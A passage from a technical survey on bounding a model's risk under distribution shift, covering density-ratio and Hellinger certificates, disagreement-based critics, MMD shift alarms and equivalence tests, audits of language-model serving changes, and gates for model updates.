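The improvement depends on knowing the norm accurately. If the operator knows only that the norm is at most 2, the limit is 92.9%, compared with 98.5% from the ordinary bound. The improvement also depends on a fairly high source risk. With a source risk of 2% and a norm of 1, the limit is 23.4% instead of 23.7%, because such a small risk constrains g very little.

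### Estimating the boundary

Kulynych and Asoodeh give two algorithms. One applies when the operator can compute the density ratio q(x)/p(x). It takes n source inputs, sorts their ratios from highest to lowest, and plots a point for each k from 1 to n. The point's horizontal position is k/n, and its height is the sum of the k highest ratios divided by n. A final rescaling makes the curve end at 1. If no ratio exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated curve is everywhere within

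√2 · M · √(log(2/δ)/n)

of the true one. For the image tasks of Breitholtz and Johansson, where M is about 11, this margin would be 30 percentage points with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05. In the running example the ratio has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not apply unless the operator caps the ratios and accounts for what the cap removes.

Nobody can write down the density of X-rays or customer records, so most operators have only samples. The other algorithm works from samples, for a class F that a computer can search. For a chosen weight s, it finds the largest value of

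E_Q[f] − s · E_P[f], over all f in F.

For each weight s, m(s) is the maximum of deployment risk minus s times source risk over the losses in the class. Every loss in the class with source risk r therefore has a deployment risk of at most m(s) + s · r. Each weight gives a straight line that bounds the deployment risk from above, and the lowest line at r gives the tightest bound. The weight s = 1 gives r plus the IPM, so the tightest bound is never worse than the IPM bound if the search for each maximum is exact. If a search stops short of the maximum, the line is too low and the bound may be invalid.

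To obtain a guarantee, the operator adds a margin for sampling error to each line before taking the lowest. The margin grows as F gets richer, so this cannot work for the class of all functions between 0 and 1. Kulynych and Asoodeh demonstrate the method on a class of linear functions, using 75,763 California census records and an equally large synthetic dataset that imitates them. The IPM between the two datasets was 0.079. With a margin set for 95% confidence, the limit was still tighter than the IPM estimate for averages below 0.15 or above 0.56, and at both extremes the slack was about half as large.

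In a related test, the functions indicated membership of 2,042 demographic groups, such as married white people over 60, and the aim was to bound each group's share of the real data given its share of the synthetic data. For rare groups, the lower limit from the IPM was always vacuous. For the smallest group, the limits from the IPM and the boundary differed by a factor of up to 500. The search over decision trees took half a second on a laptop.

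### A language model on different serving software

The density ratio is available for language models, because a model assigns a probability to every response. The two distributions are then over pairs of prompts and responses, and f scores each pair, for instance with a 1 if the response is harmful. The same pair always gets the same score, so the equivalent of covariate shift holds automatically.

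In one application the boundary has an exact formula. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one that a reward function rates highest. The returned response can be harmful only if at least one of the N is, so a model with a rate of harmful responses r has a rate after selection of at most

β(r) = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

The rate reaches this limit if the reward function scores harmful responses higher than others. With r = 0.1% and N = 10, the limit is 1.0%. The usual analysis bounds the KL divergence and applies Pinsker's inequality, which gives a limit of about 84%.

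Kulynych and Asoodeh also tested whether a safety audit carries over when a company changes how it runs a model. The source was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, run in a standard research library. The three deployment versions ran on vLLM, a program for serving models quickly. One was otherwise unchanged, and the other two stored the weights with less precision (quantisation), in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The score was the share of harmful requests the model complied with, as judged by another language model, on three sets of 100 or 200 requests.

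For each response from the source version, the researchers computed the probability that each deployment version would have given it. This gave them limits on the compliance rate without generating or judging any new responses. When the only change was the move to vLLM, the limits were fairly narrow, within about 5 percentage points of the original rate on one set of requests. The limits were loose for the quantised versions, but on one set the 4-bit version's actual rate was almost as low as the lower limit, so that limit could not have been much higher. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide range as a sign that the model needs a new audit.

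These limits are estimates, not guarantees. The probability of a response of up to 512 tokens is a product of up to 512 factors, so small differences per token can multiply into an enormous ratio. The researchers capped the ratios at e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. With a cap that large, the algorithm's error margin is uninformative for any feasible sample size.

### A certificate from the Hellinger distance

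An earlier certificate also starts from the source risk. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx.

H is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. The proof treats √p and √q as arrows of length 1, with an angle θ between them whose cosine is 1 − H². For an error rate, the result has a simple geometric form. Let ε be the source error rate, and let φ be the angle whose sine is √ε. This is the angle between √p and the nearest distribution on which the model makes no errors. Moving from √p to √q can increase this angle by at most θ, so

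deployment error rate ≤ sin²(φ + θ),

provided that φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. For other bounded losses, the certificate uses the mean and variance of the loss on source data. It requires no knowledge of the model's internal structure.

In the running example, θ is 14.3 degrees, and a source error rate of 2% makes φ 8.1 degrees. The limit is sin²(22.4°), or 14.5%, which lies between the boundary's 6.0% and total variation's 21.7%. The Hellinger distance can give a looser limit than total variation. Suppose the share of pneumonia patients rises from 0.1% to 5%, their X-rays look the same as before, and the detector's source error rate is 2%. Total variation, applied to inputs and labels together, limits the deployment error rate to 6.9%, while the Hellinger certificate gives 10.9%.

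Because the certificate requires only the model's losses, Weber and colleagues could apply it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They reported the first non-vacuous certificates at that scale. They also compared it with two Wasserstein certificates on small networks and artificial data, shifting every input by the same vector so that they could convert between the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

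In another test, a classifier learned to recognise digits by their colour, and Weber and colleagues then swapped the colours in a share of the images. The certificate was quite tight, but the case is a favourable one. If a classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error rate equals the swapped share, which is exactly the figure that both the certificate and total variation would give.

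Like those for recoloured photographs, these certificates assume a value for the distance. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data is still largely an open problem.

### Looking for labels that would make the model fail

All these bounds allow for any pattern of errors that matches the source risk. But the operator can see the model's prediction on every deployment input. If the true labels were known, the operator could compare them with the predictions to get the error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labels with the plausible labels that give the highest error rate.

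Let h be the deployed model and h′ a critic, meaning here another classifier for the same task. Their disagreement discrepancy is the probability that they disagree in deployment, minus the probability that they disagree on source data:

Δ(h,h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′).

Let y* be the rule that gives each input its true label. Disagreeing with y* is the same as making an error, so

err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + Δ(h,y*).

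This is exact, but nobody can compute Δ(h,y*) without deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it on deployment inputs, which makes Δ(h,h′) as large as possible. They then assume that the critic does at least as much damage as the truth:

Δ(h,y*) ≤ Δ(h,h′).

Substituting this into the exact formula gives the bound,

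err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ(h,h′).

Everything on the right can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled deployment inputs. With n source examples and m deployment inputs, none of them used to train the critic, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding

√((n + 4m) · log(1/δ) / (2nm)).

This is 3.4 percentage points for n = m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. It is at least 18 points for their smallest test sets, which had 68 deployment images.

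The older bound from domain adaptation uses D_H, the largest change between source and deployment inputs in how often any two classifiers in a class disagree. Fixing one of the two as the deployed model can reduce this distance but never increase it. Rosenfeld and Garg sketch a task in which a straight line separates all the source inputs from all the deployment inputs, so D_H is 1 and the older bound is vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is about 50% on this task, because a straight-line critic that agrees with the model on the source inputs can disagree with it on only about half of the deployment inputs.

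The new bound replaces λ, the joint error of the best classifier, with the assumption about the critic. That assumption can fail completely, as it does for the 1,000 alternating points on a line, where the model always predicts 0 and every deployment label is 1. Critics that predict 1 below some threshold have a discrepancy of at most 0.002, so the bound on the error rate is 0.2%, while the true error rate is 100%. The older bound still holds here because it includes λ.

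Rosenfeld and Garg consider such cases unlikely, because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low deployment error, the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated. They use critics that are linear functions of the network's features, citing evidence that such functions can remain accurate under large shifts. The critic can differ from the true rule as long as it produces at least as large an increase in disagreement.

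### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images, including satellite photographs, tumour scans and everyday objects, with both synthetic and natural shifts. The table compares it with average confidence, the simple baseline in the tests by Guillory and colleagues, and with ATC (average thresholded confidence). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of deployment inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. "Mean error" is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual error rates, in percentage points. A prediction "held" if the actual error rate was no higher than predicted. The last two columns are for networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and deployment features similar.

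| Method | Mean error, other training | Held | Mean error, domain-adversarial | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |

Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each class. There are far fewer logits than features, so a critic that uses only the logits can disagree in fewer ways. Using only the logits nearly halved the slack in the bound and made it only slightly less reliable. Reducing the features to their main directions of variation also lowered the bound, but reducing them too far made the bound invalid for many shifts.

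ATC was much more accurate on average, but it was usually too optimistic. Its estimates held in only 30% of cases, whereas estimates that erred equally often in each direction would hold in about half. The optimism also grew with the true error rate, which makes ATC least reliable under the most damaging shifts.

An operator could make ATC more cautious by adding a fixed amount to its predicted error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing the amount from labelled shifts in the other image collections. When they aimed for 95% reliability, the adjusted ATC held in 94.4% of cases with a mean error of 15.0 points, so on these measures it nearly matched the critic. But when the adjusted ATC underestimated the error rate, it did so by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic.

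Unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption about the critic, but deployment labels can sometimes confirm it later. If the measured error rate is below the bound by more than sampling error could explain, the assumption must have held. Among shifts with at least 500 deployment images, this test confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for critics on all features and 25.7% for critics on logits. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

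### Features that hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training weakens the bound for a reason that Rosenfeld and Garg could predict in advance. The method trains a network's features so that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell whether an input comes from the source or from deployment. But any critic provides a discriminator. Guess "deployment" whenever the critic and the model disagree, and "source" whenever they agree. If both kinds of input are equally common, the guess is right with probability

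½ · Q(h ≠ h′) + ½ · (1 − P(h ≠ h′)) = (1 + Δ(h,h′))/2.

If training keeps every such discriminator below 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10. This limit depends on the features and not on the true labels, so the model's error rate may rise by much more. In the experiments, the logit version held in only 75% of these cases, and its failures averaged 5.3 points, compared with 10.0 for ATC. Critics with access to all the features gave valid bounds every time, with a mean error of 19.2 points.

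Redko and colleagues' warning about aligned features therefore applies to critics as well as distances. An operator who wants to use this bound should know how the developers trained the network.

### Training the critic

The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. If the search misses the critic that maximizes the discrepancy, it underestimates the discrepancy, which makes the upper bound on the error rate lower than it should be.

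Counting disagreements gives no gradient for training to follow, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that when there are more than two classes, minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function.

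A calculation at a single input x shows why. Suppose that there are K classes, that the critic gives a score of s to the class that the model predicts, and that it gives 0 to all the others. The surrogate at this input is

p(x) · log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−s)) + q(x) · log(1 + e^s).

The left-hand term rewards agreement on source data, and the right-hand term rewards disagreement in deployment. At s = 0 the slope of the sum is q(x)/2 − p(x)(K − 1)/K. If the slope is negative, the minimum lies at a positive s, and the critic agrees with the model. This happens whenever

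q(x)/p(x) < 2(K − 1)/K.

To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree wherever q(x)/p(x) exceeds 1. The surrogate's threshold is also 1 with two classes, but it rises to 1.8 with ten, so the critic fails to disagree at inputs that are up to 80% more common in deployment. In the running example, a perfectly trained critic for a ten-class model would disagree only above x = 1.43, when the best cutoff is x = 0.25. Its discrepancy would be 0.100, about half the maximum of 0.197.

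Marchant and colleagues propose a different term for disagreement, −log(1 − π), where π is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class. Combined with the usual term for agreement, the surrogate at x becomes

−p(x) · log π − q(x) · log(1 − π),

which is lowest at π = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). This is below one half exactly when q(x) exceeds p(x), which is where the critic should disagree.

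They conclude that the new surrogate always leads to the largest discrepancy, but with three or more classes this conclusion needs another step. They treat a probability below one half for the model's class as a prediction of some other class, whereas the critic predicts whichever class has the highest probability. If the critic gives 40% to the model's class and spreads the other 60% evenly over nine classes, it has minimised the surrogate and still agrees with the model. An operator can fix this by counting the critic as disagreeing whenever π is below one half, and taking the most probable of the other classes as its label.

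In practice the new surrogate did better than the old one. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new surrogate found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them and made the bound fail less often. With either surrogate, though, the bound failed more often than it should at small values of δ. One likely reason is that some of the models had domain-adversarial training, for which the assumption about the critic is doubtful.

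They also altered some of the deployment images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error rate. The new surrogate's advantage grew with the share of altered images, and when half were altered, it found the largest discrepancy in every case. A better surrogate brings the critic closer to the worst one in its class, but it cannot help if the true labels produce a larger discrepancy than any critic in the class. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail on such data.

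### Using the source risk and the critic together

The critic of Rosenfeld and Garg does not have to respect the known source risk. A model with a 2% error rate disagrees with the true labels on 2% of source inputs, but the critic may disagree with it on 40% of them if that produces a larger discrepancy. The weights used to estimate the boundary can correct this. For any weight s,

err_Q(h) ≤ s · err_P(h) + max [ Q(h ≠ h′) − s · P(h ≠ h′) ], over all critics h′,

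provided that some critic makes the bracket at least as large as the true labels do. The weight s = 1 gives the original bound. A larger weight makes disagreement on source data more costly, which favours critics that nearly fit the source labels. In the running example, with critics that can represent any function and a source error rate of 2%, a weight of 1 gives a limit of 21.7%, and the best weight, about 2.5, gives 6.0%. The operator has to train one critic for each weight, and the assumption must hold for whichever weight gives the final limit.

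## Turning a distance into an alarm

An operator who can tolerate a risk increase of τ can turn a bound into an alarm by dividing τ by the loss constant c. The risk changes by at most c · D_F(P,Q), so it cannot rise by more than τ as long as

D_F(P,Q) ≤ τ/c.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the MMD threshold is 0.05 for a loss with norm 1 and 0.005 for a loss with norm 10.

In the running example, the source inputs follow N(0,1) and the loss has norm 1. If the mean moves right by 0.11, the MMD reaches 0.05 and sets off the alarm, although the risk has risen by only 0.03. The risk does not exceed the tolerance until the mean has moved by 0.19, so shifts between 0.11 and 0.19 cause false alarms. Any leftward shift of more than 0.11 also causes a false alarm, since it lowers the risk.

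### Three outcomes

Samples give the operator a confidence interval for the distance rather than its true value. Comparing the interval with the threshold has three possible outcomes.

| Interval for the distance | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit at or below τ/c | The risk has risen by at most τ, if the assumptions hold | Keep the model running |
| Lower limit above τ/c | The bound cannot rule out harm, but harm is not shown | Investigate, preferably with labels |
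| Threshold inside the interval | Undecided | Collect more inputs |

The bound assumes covariate shift and a loss constant at least as large as the true one. If the estimated distance is too uncertain to compare with the threshold, the operator can collect more inputs. But if the true distance is above the threshold, the operator needs labels or a tighter bound to show that the model's risk is acceptable.

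Suppose that in the running example, where Q is N(0.5,1), two samples of 10,000 inputs give an estimated MMD equal to the true one, 0.217. The 95% interval then runs from 0.139 to 0.295. With a tolerance of 0.05, the operator should investigate, and the risk has in fact risen by 0.114. With a tolerance of 0.15, the case is undecided. Samples of 100,000 would narrow the interval to 0.192–0.242, and the operator would then investigate at the 0.15 tolerance even though the true increase is within it.

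The "safe" outcome corresponds to an equivalence test, which pharmacologists introduced to check whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Liu and Gandy (2026) develop such tests for the MMD in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. The data must refute the null hypothesis that the distance is at least some margin θ, which is τ/c for a risk alarm.

### Testing for no shift at all

Most shift detectors use a different null hypothesis, that P and Q are identical. They raise an alarm when the estimated distance is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce. For the MMD, an operator usually finds this threshold by pooling the two samples, shuffling them into two new groups many times and recomputing the distance each time. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025) proposes a variant that avoids this slow step, because its test statistic approximately follows a standard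 normal distribution when nothing has shifted.

Liu and Gandy give two reasons why such a test cannot establish that two distributions are practically equivalent. The test may raise no alarm because the sample is too small. And since two real distributions are almost never identical, a large enough sample will always trigger an alarm.

A threshold from Gretton and colleagues illustrates both problems. For a kernel that never exceeds 1 and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, their test raises an alarm when the estimated MMD reaches 4.88/√n, where n is the size of each sample. The table converts this threshold into a rightward shift in the running example, assuming the estimate equals the true distance.

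| Inputs in each sample | MMD that sets off the alarm | Shift of the mean | Risk increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.488 | 1.18 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

An operator with a tolerance of 0.05 would get no warning of some harmful shifts with 100 inputs, and would get alarms about trivial ones with a million. Shuffling gives a more sensitive test than this threshold, which has to hold for every distribution, but the alarm level still falls as the sample grows and doesn't depend on the operator's tolerance.

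No test is guaranteed to detect every shift from a fixed number of inputs. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing n² inputs from P and defining Q as the uniform distribution over them. A sample of n inputs from Q has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it can't be distinguished from a sample from P. If P is continuous, the total variation between P and Q is 1, but the MMD is typically no more than 1/n because Q is built from a large sample from P. For a loss with norm 1, this undetectable shift therefore typically changes the risk by no more than 1/n.

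### How much data a certificate needs

To certify safety, the operator must add a margin for sampling error to the estimated distance and still stay below τ/c. In its sharpest form, the inequality of Gretton and colleagues gives a margin of

√(K/n) · (4 + 2√log(2/δ)),

where K is the kernel's largest value and δ is the probability of error. With K = 1 and 95% confidence, this is 7.84/√n. Even if the estimated distance is exactly zero, certification therefore requires

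n ≥ (7.84 · c/τ)².

| Tolerated risk increase | Inputs per sample, norm 1 | Inputs per sample, norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6,150 | 615,000 |
| 0.05 | 24,600 | 2.46 million |
| 0.01 | 615,000 | 61.5 million |

Halving the tolerance or doubling the norm quadruples the required sample size. Computing the full MMD for two samples of 2.46 million inputs requires about 12 trillion kernel evaluations.

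Greater confidence requires far fewer additional inputs. With a tolerance of 0.05 and norm 1, raising the confidence to 97.5% increases the number of inputs needed from 24,600 to about 27,000. An operator who checks a new batch every week and wants 95% confidence that all 52 limits in a year are valid needs about 36,300 inputs per batch.

Because of sampling noise, the estimated distance is unlikely to be exactly zero even when the distribution has not shifted. In the running example, an operator would typically need about 31,000 inputs to certify that an unchanged distribution poses no harm. The Wasserstein distance converges slowly in high dimensions, so the number needed can be impractically large. For inputs distributed uniformly in 20 dimensions, a loss of slope 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, it exceeds 10²⁷.

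Gretton and colleagues call their bounds conservative. Liu and Gandy propose two equivalence tests that avoid worst-case margins. The first approximates the distribution of the estimated MMD by a normal distribution. It is powerful, but it can declare two distributions equivalent too often when θ is small, as it is when a large loss constant makes τ/c small. The second resamples the data to estimate the sampling error. It controls false declarations of equivalence better for any size of θ, but it recognises equivalent distributions less often.

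Liu and Gandy also propose choosing θ from the data, as the smallest margin at which the test has a chosen power. A risk alarm cannot use this margin directly, because its margin has to come from the tolerance. But an operator can multiply the data-based margin by c to find out in advance how small a risk increase the available data could rule out.

### Detected shifts and real harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared two-sample tests as monitors for image classifiers. They altered handwritten digits and small colour photographs by adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class and making adversarial changes. Then they counted how often each test raised an alarm at a 5% significance level.

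The best method compared the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class separately, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 deployment images and 79% from 10,000. The MMD worked best on features from an untrained neural network, where it detected 43% from 100 images and 61% from 1,000. The researchers didn't test the MMD on more than 1,000 images because kernel methods scale badly with sample size.

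Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the source and deployment data showed the same objects photographed from opposite sides. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed were split at random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, which leaned slightly less to the right than those in the training set. This shift did not noticeably affect accuracy either.

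Rabanser and colleagues needed some labels to judge a shift's harm. They trained a second classifier to tell source images from deployment images, picked the images it most confidently assigned to deployment, and checked the original model's accuracy on those. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But because the method measures accuracy on the most unusual images rather than across all of deployment, it can exaggerate the harm when only a few inputs have changed.

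Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, explicitly distinguish shift from harm for medical models. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose first testing for shift, for example with the MMD. If that test finds a significant change, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. The second test measures what the operator most needs to know, but it requires deployment labels. Because it runs only if the first test finds a shift, a harmful shift can also go unexamined when the first test has too little data to detect it.

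### Changes in language-model services

A newer use of the MMD is to check whether a company has changed a language model it runs for others. The company may, for instance, store the weights at lower precision to save money without telling its users. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt contain the same token.

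With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test detected reduced precision and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

They also compared distance with performance on a set of programming problems. The squared MMD between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart despite similar accuracy, often because both versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways. For instance, one service returned incorrect code, while a low-precision version produced nonsense.

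The reverse error is also possible, because the MMD with this kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt are "AB" and "BA", and the original model gives each half the time. A modified model gives "AA" and "BB" half the time each. Both models put A in each position half the time, so the MMD is zero, even though accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%. A score that depends on how tokens combine lies outside this kernel's function space, so the risk bound does not apply to it.

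Gao and colleagues mention a kernel that avoids both problems when a program can check the answers. It compares responses only by whether they pass the check, so the test detects only changes in accuracy. This is the kernel built from the loss itself. A monitor without labels can't compute it, but the auditor can, because the auditor can score every response.

Later work disagrees about how reliable the test is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports a power below 0.2, and usually close to 0.05, for detecting reduced precision in a smaller model. It also finds that the MMD between two copies of the same model can be quite large if they run on different software, and concludes that such tests cannot be fully trusted. If the software does change the distribution of responses, the test is right to detect it, but the detection does not prove that the provider has substituted a worse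 model.

*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative to the MMD that ranks one response from the service among about 100 from a trusted copy. If the two models match, every rank should be equally likely. Like the MMD, this test checks for any difference in distribution, so it has the same limitation when used as evidence of harm.

*AgentProv* (2026) extends MMD tests to agents, language models that act by calling software tools. It compares how often two versions of an agent choose each tool in a set of prepared situations. The kernel is 1 if two samples have the same situation and the same tool choice, and 0 otherwise, so the test will detect any difference in these frequencies given enough samples.

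With such a kernel, the loss constant is the norm of s, the score given to each combination of situation and choice. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If an auditor considers four combinations harmful and scores them 1 and all others 0, the norm is 2, so the rate of harmful choices can differ between the versions by at most twice the MMD. But an auditor who knows which choices are harmful can count them, which gives the change in the rate directly, including its sign.

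### A gate for model updates

TRACE, a system by Anjidani and colleagues, uses a distance to help decide whether to replace an old model h, trained on source data from P, with a new model h′, trained on shifted data from Q. It bounds the size of the change in source risk, |R_P(h′) − R_P(h)|, by the sum of four terms.

| Term | What it measures | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's generalization gap | Its risk under P against its average training loss | Overfitting |
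| New model's generalization gap | Its risk under Q against its average training loss | Overfitting |
| Empirical discrepancy | The old model's training loss against the new model's | A shift in the data or unstable retraining |
| Covariate shift penalty | The new model's risk under Q against its risk under P | Inputs that have moved far from the source |

Each term is the absolute difference between two consecutive quantities in this sequence: the old model's source risk, the old model's training loss, the new model's training loss, the new model's risk under Q, and the new model's risk under P. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the terms is at least the absolute difference between the first and last quantities.

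Only the covariate shift penalty is a risk change of the kind an IPM bounds, and TRACE bounds it by W1 times a loss constant. That constant can be too small, because the proof does not account for how label probabilities vary with the input. To compute the empirical discrepancy, Anjidani and colleagues split it into the effect of the new data on the old model and the effect of changing the model. The first brings in W1 again, multiplied by the old model's loss constant. The second is at most a constant times the average distance between the two models' outputs on the new inputs.

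To decide on updates, they use a shorter gate score, which is that average output distance plus the new model's loss constant times W1. They tested it on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The old model was trained on photographs, and the 20 candidate replacements were versions fine-tuned on sketches. A candidate counted as harmful if it raised the risk on photographs by more than a set threshold.

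The score's rank correlation with the change in risk was 0.944, against 0.874 in absolute value for a baseline that uses only the model's confidence. At a threshold of 0.13, which classified 11 of the 20 candidates as harmful, the score separated harmful from safe candidates perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful candidate scores higher than a random safe one) of 1.000. The baseline's AUROC was 0.980 because it put only 2 of the 99 possible pairs in the wrong order. The methods tied at the two other thresholds in the paper's appendix, 0.10 and 0.23.

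This success is not evidence for using a distance as an alarm. According to the appendix, W1 and the MMD were almost constant across the 20 candidates, so the ranking came from the difference between the models' outputs. Testing the distance would require candidates trained on data that had shifted by different amounts.

In another experiment in the paper, Anjidani and colleagues adapted a photograph classifier to paintings, choosing 50 more paintings to label in each of five rounds. They compared two strategies, one choosing paintings to minimise W1 from the photographs and the other to minimise the MMD. They conclude from a rise in the difference in outputs, from 28 to 67, that the MMD strategy made the model unstable and harmed its performance on photographs. But in every round, the error on photographs changed less under the MMD strategy than under the W1 strategy. After the last round,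 it had changed by 4.5 percentage points under the MMD strategy and 5.1 under the W1 strategy, although the difference in outputs was larger under the MMD strategy, at 67 against 45.

### The bound's value against the true change

On seven synthetic datasets in the paper's appendix, the W1 version of TRACE's bound was between 34 and 131 times the true change in risk. The true change was below 0.05 on five of the seven, but the bound was never lower than 0.57, even when the data had not shifted. A gate that required the bound itself to be below 0.05 would have rejected every update.

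For the painting experiment, Anjidani and colleagues report ratios of about 6 to 30. These ratios divide a value in units of cross-entropy by a change in error measured in percentage points, so they compare unlike quantities. The numerator, which ranges from 40 to 80, equals the paper's simpler ranking score in every row, rather than the full bound. With the limits the researchers placed on the models' outputs, cross-entropy cannot exceed about 27 even with 1,000 classes, so a bound of 40 or more is vacuous.

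An operator who still has labelled source data can avoid the bound by running the new model on that data. Anjidani and colleagues agree that the net change is straightforward to measure, and offer the four terms mainly to explain it. Their gate is meant for decisions made without fresh source labels.

### Following a gradual shift

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that shifts often happen slowly to estimate a model's performance instead of bounding its change. In each period, the method computes an optimal transport plan linking the new inputs to the previous period's. Following these links back connects every current input to some of the original labelled examples. The method uses a weighted mixture of those examples' labels as the current input's label and compares it with the model's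 prediction.

The guarantee rests on a smoothness assumption. For class labels, it requires that, for inputs xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁ from consecutive periods,

TV(pᵢ(y|xᵢ), pᵢ₋₁(y|xᵢ₋₁)) ≤ Lᵢ · ‖xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁‖,

where TV is the total variation between the label distributions. If W1 between the inputs of periods i − 1 and i is at most εᵢ, the theorem states that after t periods

|true risk − estimated risk| ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + L_tε_t.

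The proof takes the links one at a time. At each link, the label distribution changes by at most Lᵢ times the distance the inputs move, which is at most εᵢ on average. The bound on the estimate's error therefore grows with time. If every L is 1 and the inputs move by 0.01 a week, the estimate could be wrong by 0.05 after five weeks and by 0.52 after a year.

Taken literally, the assumption rules out any concept shift at an input that can occur in two consecutive periods, because the right-hand side is then zero. But the proof needs the inequality only for inputs that the plans link, so labels can move with their inputs. This weaker condition is more plausible when the distribution shifts in small steps. If two classes of points rotate gradually around each other, a plan for two degrees of rotation mostly links points of the same class, but a single plan from the first period to the last may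 link each class to the other.

The method also measures its own uncertainty by computing the standard deviation of the loss over each input's mixture of labels, then averaging over inputs. When this average exceeds 0.1, the method requests true labels for the most uncertain half of the current inputs. For an error rate, the average would reach 0.1 if, for example, a fifth of the inputs were linked to right and wrong labels in equal proportion and each remaining input were linked only to right labels or only to wrong ones.

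Koebler and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives, including a single transport plan from the first period to the current one. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points. ATC is the confidence-based method that Rosenfeld and Garg also tested.

| Gradual shift | ATC | Single plan | Gradual plans | Gradual plans with requested labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
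| Two crescent-shaped classes, rotating | 36.8 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits, rotating | 48.4 | 21.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, average of seven alterations | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Without labels, the method was not always reliable. On another synthetic dataset, its average error was about 29 points. Requesting labels reduced this to about 3.

Choosing which inputs to label mainly reduced how many labels the method needed. On the synthetic datasets, the method made 10 to 15 requests over 100 periods, while choosing inputs at random took 22 to 35 requests for a similar accuracy. Each request in the digits experiment covered 100 images, though, and labels for 100 randomly chosen images would alone give that period's accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

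The most realistic test used American school yearbooks. Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify portraits from 1930–1934 by gender, then tracked its accuracy on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest that it dropped because the hairstyles of male students around 1980 resembled those of female students in the training data. Only their method detected the drop, and it needed additional labels to follow the recovery.

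They also tried to check the smoothness assumption on the portraits. For each pair of consecutive periods, they found the two closest images with different labels and estimated L as 1 divided by the distance between them. This requires labels and gives only a lower limit on L, because more images could reveal a closer pair. The sum built from these estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the method's actual error, so it gives some indication of when to distrust the performance estimate, but it is not a guaranteed limit on the error.

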